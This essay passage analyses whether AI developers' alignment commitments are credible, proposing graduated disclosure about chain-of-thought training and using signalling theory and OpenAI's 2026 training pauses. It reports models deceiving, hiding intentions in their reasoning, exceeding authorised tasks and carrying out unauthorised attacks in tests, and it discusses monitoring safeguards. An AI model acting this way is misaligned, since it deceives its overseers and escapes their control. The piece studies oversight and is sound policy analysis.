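Both wordings leave a loophole. A company that applied a little pressure may not have applied "too much", and a company that applied it through a software error did not do so intentionally. In reinforcement learning, for example, a grader, often another model, scores each attempt at a task. If a wrong setting sends the grader the chain of thought as well as the answer, training starts to reward reasoning that looks good, even though nobody intended this.

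The scale below is an illustration, and no developer or regulator uses it. Each level includes everything in the levels above it in the table, which is possible only because the scale covers one promise.

| Level | Disclosure | Reader | Check | Words still open to dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The promise "No score used in training depends on the text of the chain of thought", with a dated record of any change to it | Public | Anyone can compare versions | "Depends on", "chain of thought" |
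| 2 | On the day of each release, whether any grader received the chain of thought, and in what percentage of training attempts | Public | A named executive signs the statement | "Release", "attempt" |
| 3 | Within 30 days of discovering an accident, its dates, cause, size and remedy; also a list of all graders and the text each receives | Public for accidents, an assessor for the list | The assessor compares the list with the code of 20 graders that it chooses | "Accident", "discovering", "grader" |
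| 4 | All grader code and complete training logs | The assessor, which publishes its conclusion without needing approval | The assessor searches 3,000 randomly chosen attempts for reasoning sent to a grader | "Complete", "training" |
| 5 | The same records for any model that generated training data, and saved versions of the model from before and after each accident | Two assessors and a regulator; the public gets both conclusions | The assessors test whether the accident made the reasoning a worse guide to the model's behaviour | "Generated", "worse guide" |

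Suppose an error sends the reasoning to a grader in 0.1% of attempts, and nobody at the company notices. At the first two levels, the company publishes a false statement in good faith. At the third, the assessor might find the error, but only if it happens to choose the affected grader. At the fourth, a random sample of 3,000 attempts has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999^3000) of including at least one affected attempt. A sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance, so "the assessor examined the logs" means little without the sample size.

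If the company does notice the error, the second level is already quite informative, because the public learns that the error affected 0.1% of attempts, rather than only that the company intends to avoid it.

Some practices would remain in dispute even at the highest level:

- A developer deducts points for very long reasoning, to save money. The score depends on the length of the text but not on what it says.
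- Staff delete embarrassing passages from an older model's reasoning, then train a new model to imitate the rest. No grader scores anything.
- The product shows users a summary of the reasoning, and a grader scores the summary.

In each case, the developer could plausibly claim to have kept its promise. The promise could include a clause for each case, but it would get longer every year. The promise could also become irrelevant if models started to reason in a form that people can't read, because a developer could then keep a promise about "text" while training the real reasoning however it liked.

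### Precise rules and broad standards

Precise rules often go out of date. The EU's template asks developers to choose a size band for each kind of data, and OpenAI chose the highest band for text, images, audio and video. If other frontier developers do the same, the bands will not distinguish between them. Precise rules also encourage developers to do the minimum. For example, a developer given a list of 12 topics can write only one sentence on each.

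A broad standard would last longer. It might require a developer to disclose anything that could change a reader's judgement of whether the model's reasoning is trustworthy, which would cover the edited reasoning and the graded summary without naming either. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe a similar standard in company reporting, where information is "material" if leaving it out could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. But AI developers have had very little time to work out what "material" means, compared with decades for accountants and courts. Until someone else settles the meaning, the developer applies its own, as OpenAI did when it clarified its framework for GPT-5.3-Codex.

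OpenAI's two training-data documents offer some evidence that precise questions lead to more disclosure. OpenAI disclosed more to the EU, particularly where the template asked for a date, a name or a size. The comparison is imperfect because one document covers a single model and the other covers all of them, and the EU's power to impose large fines may also explain the difference. OpenAI also avoided a yes-or-no question by answering "Other", so someone still has to reject bad answers even when the questions are precise.

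The best policy would probably combine a short list of precise questions, backed by a broad duty to disclose, with a yearly review by someone other than the developer. For the chain of thought, the developer would publish the percentage from the second level and would also have to disclose any other training step likely to make the reasoning look better than it is. An assessor with access to the logs would decide which steps qualified.

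## Whether voluntary alignment commitments are credible without defined disclosure

A developer can promise in very precise words never to train on the chain of thought, and outsiders may still have no good reason to believe it. The argument that alignment commitments need defined disclosure behind them has three steps:

1. A promise is credible if outsiders would notice a breach and the breach would cost the developer something.
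2. Outsiders cannot observe how a developer trains its models.
3. They would therefore seldom notice a broken promise about training, so the promise alone gives them little reason for belief.

The argument is mostly right for promises about training and internal use, but each step needs some qualification.

### Testing the three steps

Suppose a developer cares only about money. It gains G by breaking a promise and loses L if outsiders find out, which happens with probability p. It keeps the promise only if p × L is at least G. For example, suppose it has promised not to train on the chain of thought. Doing so would save it $20 million, and exposure would cost it $500 million in lost customers. It keeps its promise if the chance of exposure is at least 4%. At 1%, the expected loss is only $5 million, so it breaks the promise. A larger penalty can make up for a small chance of exposure, but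 no penalty is large enough if the chance is zero.

Some developers will keep a promise even when nobody can check it, because their staff believe in it. But outsiders can't tell which developers these are. If 60% of developers are sincere and every developer makes the same promise, a reader who hears it from one of them should still put the chance that it is sincere at 60%. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political-science paper, describes the general problem that people can't credibly reveal private information when others know they have a reason to misrepresent it.

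The formula also assumes that every breach is deliberate. Several companies have accidentally trained on the chain of thought. A threat of punishment does little about an error that the developer hasn't noticed, so someone has to look for such errors.

Customers usually cannot check whether a developer has kept an alignment commitment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports a typical claim by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought. Customers never see the training procedure, and reading the model's reasoning wouldn't settle the matter, because a model that had learned to hide its intentions would produce innocent-looking text. But some alignment commitments do not concern training. If a developer promises to publish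 the principles that it trains its models to follow, anyone can see whether it has.

Even without disclosure, a developer's record and the risk of leaks give some reason to believe its promises about training. This may be enough for a customer choosing a writing assistant, but it is weak grounds for a government deciding whether to let a company automate its own research.

### Cheap talk, costly signals and verifiable claims

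Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making or abandoning it. A costly signal is a statement or action that involves a loss for the sender. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023) explains how governments and companies could use costly signals to show their intentions for AI, and distinguishes four mechanisms. The last column of the table gives illustrative examples of each mechanism applied to alignment commitments.

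| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example from CSET | Possible version for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | If it breaks a public commitment | A public commitment to test models | A dated promise not to train on the chain of thought |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities | A secure room where assessors can read training logs |
| Installment costs | Over time | Continuing verification of AI systems | Monitoring of every training run |
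| Reducible costs | At the start, though later gains may offset them | Investment in more interpretable models | A slower model with readable reasoning, which customers may later prefer |

Most alignment commitments are meant to tie a company's hands, which works only if an audience can see a breach. If the company breaks the commitment in secret, the commitment is cheap talk again. Sunk costs do not have this weakness, because the company has already spent the money. But paying for a secure room, for example, shows only that the company was willing to spend the money, and it might never let anyone in.

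CSET warns that signals can be noisy and that companies and governments may see the costs of those signals differently. It adds that revealing enough to be believed can conflict with privacy and security, a problem graduated disclosure is meant to solve.

In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement whose truth people can assess using evidence and arguments. They point out that passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technologies, laws and institutions that surround flying, not because of its publicity about safety.

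"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" lists sample claims that AI developers might make, and these vary widely in how easy they are to check. "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" refers to a document, so an auditor could compare it with the company's records. It is hard to imagine what record would refute a promise to act in line with society's interests.

The report also describes a method from aviation and nuclear safety that separates a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. The claim might be that no grader received the model's chain of thought. The evidence would be the grader code and training logs. The argument would have to show that the logs are complete and that the assessor read enough of them. A developer that publishes only the claim omits the evidence and argument that others need to judge it.

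Brundage and colleagues concede that not all important claims can be verified. A company's statement that it did not "intentionally" train on the reasoning is one example, because logs record events but not intent. The company could avoid this problem by making a promise about what the logs record instead.

### Five developers and the meaning of silence

One might expect a developer with good evidence to publish it even without a rule. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this idea in 1981. If a seller can prove the quality of its product, buyers will take silence as a sign of low quality, so every seller except the worst has a reason to disclose.

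In a simple model, five developers do alignment work of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Readers know that there is one developer of each quality, but not which is which. Disclosure is free, and a developer that discloses proves its exact quality. Readers value each silent developer at the average quality of all the silent ones, and each developer wants the highest value it can get.

1. If all five are silent, readers value each at 3. Developers 4 and 5 can do better by disclosing, so they do.
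2. The silent developers are now 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2. Developer 3 discloses.
3. That leaves 1 and 2, with an average of 1.5. Developer 2 discloses.
4. Only developer 1 is still silent, and readers correctly value it at 1.

If disclosing lowers a developer's payoff by 0.8, to account for staff time, lawyers and the secrets it gives away, developer 4 still discloses, because 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 is more than 3. Developer 3 does too, because 2.2 is more than 2. Developer 2 would get 1.2 by disclosing and 1.5 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and readers can no longer distinguish it from developer 1, the worst, which is also silent.

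This second result also depends on what readers initially expected. If they assumed that only the worst developer would be silent, they would value silence at 1, and Developer 2 would pay to disclose because 1.2 is more than 1.

The result fails if developers can lie. Developer 1 would claim to be a 5, and readers would have to ignore every developer's claims. Grossman and Milgrom's argument therefore doesn't make an unverifiable promise about training credible.

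### Why readers are too generous

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game. A sender with private information chose whether to reveal it to a receiver, who then had to act. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to react, and on average they predicted those reactions accurately. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback.

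In the example with five developers, now suppose half of the readers assume a silent developer has average quality, 3, while the other half correctly infer the average quality of the silent group. A silent developer's value is then midway between 3 and that group's true average.

| Readers | Silent if disclosure is free | Silent if disclosure costs 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| All sceptical | 1 | 1 and 2 |
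| Half sceptical, half generous | 1 and 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |

When readers are generous and disclosure has a modest cost, most of the developers say nothing. This is closer to what AI companies do, since most of those in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index published no risk evaluations at release.

A laboratory game is very different from the market for AI models, and some readers, such as rival developers and government institutes, are experts. But the finding about feedback is worrying, because a player in a repeated game can learn what a sender was hiding, while someone who trusts a developer's silence about its training may not find out for years, if ever, whether that was a mistake.

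An article on VoxEU, a website where economists present research, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". Defined disclosure levels would make silence easier to notice, because readers would know what a company was supposed to publish and by when, and a journalist could name any missing item. A common format would also make disclosure easier for developers, who would not each have to invent one, and would let readers compare the answers. An assessor could supply the proof that the theory assumes.

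Disclosure levels would also affect what readers expect. If everyone knew that a report on the chain of thought was due on the day of release, readers would be more likely to assume the worst about a company that didn't publish one, and developer 2 would have a reason to accept the loss of 0.8.

A developer may be silent about a test result because it has not run the test. The senders in Jin and colleagues' experiment already had their information, whereas an AI company can choose not to collect it. A disclosure level therefore has to require developers to report when they have not run a test.

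### OpenAI's pauses as signals

Several of OpenAI's decisions in 2026 look like costly signals, because the company gave up something it wanted. On 18 August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the use it monitored.

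The 18 August announcement was only one of four such disclosures between July and September.

| Decision | What outsiders could see for themselves | What rested on OpenAI's word |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in internal use of a model built for long tasks, disclosed on 20 July | Very little | That the pause happened, its causes and the new safeguards |
| Two-week training pause, disclosed on 18 August | Very little | Its length, the runs it covered and its cost |
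| Pause in training and tool use for the most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October | Very little | Its scope, the security fixes and the date it ended |
| Decision of 28 September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | Whether the model went on sale | The test results and the reason |

The timing of the disclosures made checking harder. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explained that the model built for long tasks had failed in ways that earlier tests missed, but it was published several weeks after limited use had resumed, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI ended the September pause after 11 days. OpenAI did not disclose this until 23 October, so for 22 days anyone who relied on its last announcement would have believed that training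 was still paused.

*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) suggests judging any such signal by its "fakeability", or how easily a developer could send it without doing what it stands for. A training pause is easy to fake because a company could stop one run, give its chips to another and announce a pause without anyone outside knowing. Shelving a product that customers expected is much harder to fake, though a company could easily misstate the reason, for example by citing safety when the model was too expensive to run. Nothing in the public record suggests that OpenAI did either of these things.

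OpenAI gave a fairly specific explanation for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes went beyond its authorised task. It also did worse on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the original report did not name them.

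Outside evidence makes this account plausible but doesn't confirm it. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. The model completed unauthorised attacks on simulated targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. So the model's family had a known tendency to exceed its instructions, but only OpenAI had measured whether GPT-6.1 was worse.

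A company can publish much more about a model it doesn't release to the public. According to DGI's *The Deferral Trap*, Anthropic issued a 244-page system card in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners.

### How much did the pauses cost?

A signal's credibility depends on its net cost, and OpenAI could recover some of what it gave up. It planned to keep refining the model behind GPT-6.1 Astra, and the work could feed into later versions, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. In CSET's terms, that makes the cost partly reducible. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought the August pause was a legitimate effort but that more researchers would have left without it (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). If restraint helps companies keep their staff, they will show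 more of it, which is welcome, but each instance will then be weaker evidence of what a company would do when restraint seriously harmed its interests.

A voluntary pause can also be read in opposite ways. Four days before OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. OpenAI may have had higher standards than Anthropic, or its models may have been harder to control. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. That is a reasonable judgement of OpenAI's conduct, but nobody could tell from the two announcements which company's models were safer.

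In August, OpenAI wrote that when its monitors raise a top-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. During the incident of 20 September, the system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but OpenAI stopped the training run only about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI may have had a good explanation. The alert might not have been top priority, or staff might have restrained the agent before they stopped the whole run. But outsiders could see that the delay needed explaining because OpenAI had published the 30-minute limit in August and a timeline of the incident in September. If it had promised only to "respond promptly", they would have had no standard to compare the timeline with.

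A defined disclosure level for pauses could require a developer to report the start and end dates within a few days of each, the names and scores of the tests behind the decision, and an assessor's confirmation from computing records. OpenAI said in August that it intended to involve external organisations. When METR and Redwood Research published the results of their monitoring exercise in October, OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*.

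Even a fully verified pause would leave most alignment commitments unverified. It would show that OpenAI was willing to lose two weeks, but it would not directly show whether a grader saw the chain of thought.

### Whistleblowers, auditors and courts

A promise can be credible without published levels. Transformer argues that protecting whistleblowers would help because deceptive companies would be more likely to get caught. How much it would help depends on how many employees know about a breach. If 200 know and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If only ten know, it is about 10%. Real employees do not decide independently, though, since one dismissal can frighten the others out of reporting.

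Brundage and colleagues add in their 2020 report that employees can raise such concerns only if they are well informed about what their company is doing. Employees also need to know what the company promised. If it promised that no grader would receive the chain of thought, an engineer who sees a grader receive it can report a breach. If it promised only to avoid "too much" pressure on the chain of thought, she has to guess whether she has seen a breach, and she risks her job by reporting it.

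Confidential audits, which the 2020 report also discusses, work better for checking promises about training, because the auditor can read the logs. But the audit reassures only the company and its auditor unless the public learns what the auditor examined and concluded. A developer that commits to releasing this information has a disclosure policy with two levels, one for the auditor and one for the public, so the audit is more a form of graduated disclosure than an alternative to it.

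Legal liability adds a penalty for a breach. In the example of the $20 million saving, a single fine under SB 53, at most $1 million, would not deter the developer even if it were certain to get caught. Damage to its reputation would matter much more. A court case can also reveal internal documents, but somebody first has to suspect a breach. California sued OpenAI only after the attack on Hugging Face was public. Brundage and colleagues also discuss commitments that bind a company through its own legal structure, which are harder to abandon than a promise in a blog post but no easier to check.

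Each of these makes exposure more likely or more damaging, and they work best in combination. A developer with protected employees, a capable auditor and a real threat of fines might be credible with a fairly short public report. Few developers have all three today, so the case for defined disclosure is strong now, but it would weaken if these other safeguards matured.

### A disclosure policy is also a promise

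One objection to a voluntary disclosure policy is that it is just another promise. If outsiders shouldn't trust a developer to keep its alignment commitments, it seems odd to trust it to disclose honestly whether it kept them. A further promise to be honest would have the same problem.

A broken promise to disclose is easier to detect than a broken alignment commitment. Suppose a developer commits to publishing, on the first day of each quarter, the percentage of training attempts in which a grader received the chain of thought. If no figure appears on 1 April, anyone can see that the developer missed the deadline. Outsiders need no further disclosure to check whether the figure was published.

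Readers still have to trust that a published number is true, because a developer that would break its promise about training might also publish a false number. A precise false claim is riskier for the developer than a vague one, since an employee or a leaked log can disprove it and the law may punish it. But readers still need an assessor to check the number, and they then have to trust the assessor. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors themselves need oversight and a reputation to protect. The final check has to come from people who lose something if the statement is false and who do not depend on the developer for their living.

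A company can also withdraw the whole policy, as Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Outsiders noticed at once because both versions were public. A published voluntary policy therefore lets outsiders see that a company is changing course, but only a law or a contract could prevent the change.

Arms control provides some evidence that promises can hold without an authority to enforce them. States mostly rely on the threat that others will respond in kind. According to Brundage and colleagues, such agreements do better when the line between allowed and forbidden is clear, when each side can check the others, and when few states have to take part. There are few frontier developers, so the last condition is already partly met, but most alignment commitments lack clear lines and checks. Even widely accepted agreements can be broken, as when Syria's government used chemical weapons despite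 the ban.

### Lessons from older disclosure rules

Governments have long required companies to reveal risks. Mary Graham's essay *Disclosure Dilemmas*, prompted by the White House commitments of 2023, draws on the history of financial reports, car safety ratings and food labels. Disclosure rules assume that people will use standard, comparable information to choose better products, and that companies will improve their products in response. But companies may publish information that nobody can use, buyers may have no real choice, and the rules themselves are political compromises that can favour some companies over others.

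Financial reporting is her most encouraging example, though its early rules were weak. The American securities laws of 1933 and 1934 did not at first require a standard format, and they left out railroads and banks. Felix Frankfurter, who advised President Roosevelt, called the reporting requirement "a modest first installment". Investors came to rely on the reports, accountants, auditors and rating agencies built businesses on them, and Congress strengthened the rules after successive crises. Accountants later proposed international standards, which 168 countries have adopted.

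Graham concludes that disclosure rules can take years or decades to make products safer, and that governments must keep monitoring, revising and enforcing them. This suggests that a first set of disclosure levels for AI can be short and imperfect, as long as someone is responsible for improving it. It also suggests the levels need regular users with a stake in their accuracy. Insurers and business customers could serve as those users, as investors did, though few insurers or customers seem to ask for evidence about training at present.

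The comparison with finance has limits. Investors eventually learn whether a company's reported profits were real, because a company without money cannot pay its bills. Similarly, another laboratory can repeat the crash test behind a car's rating. A false statement about how a developer trained a model may never be exposed so clearly, so users of AI disclosures would correct their mistakes more slowly. Models also change within months, while securities rules had decades to improve. Those rules improved largely because of financial crises, but waiting for a crisis is a poor way to improve AI disclosure because a serious failure may not allow a second attempt.
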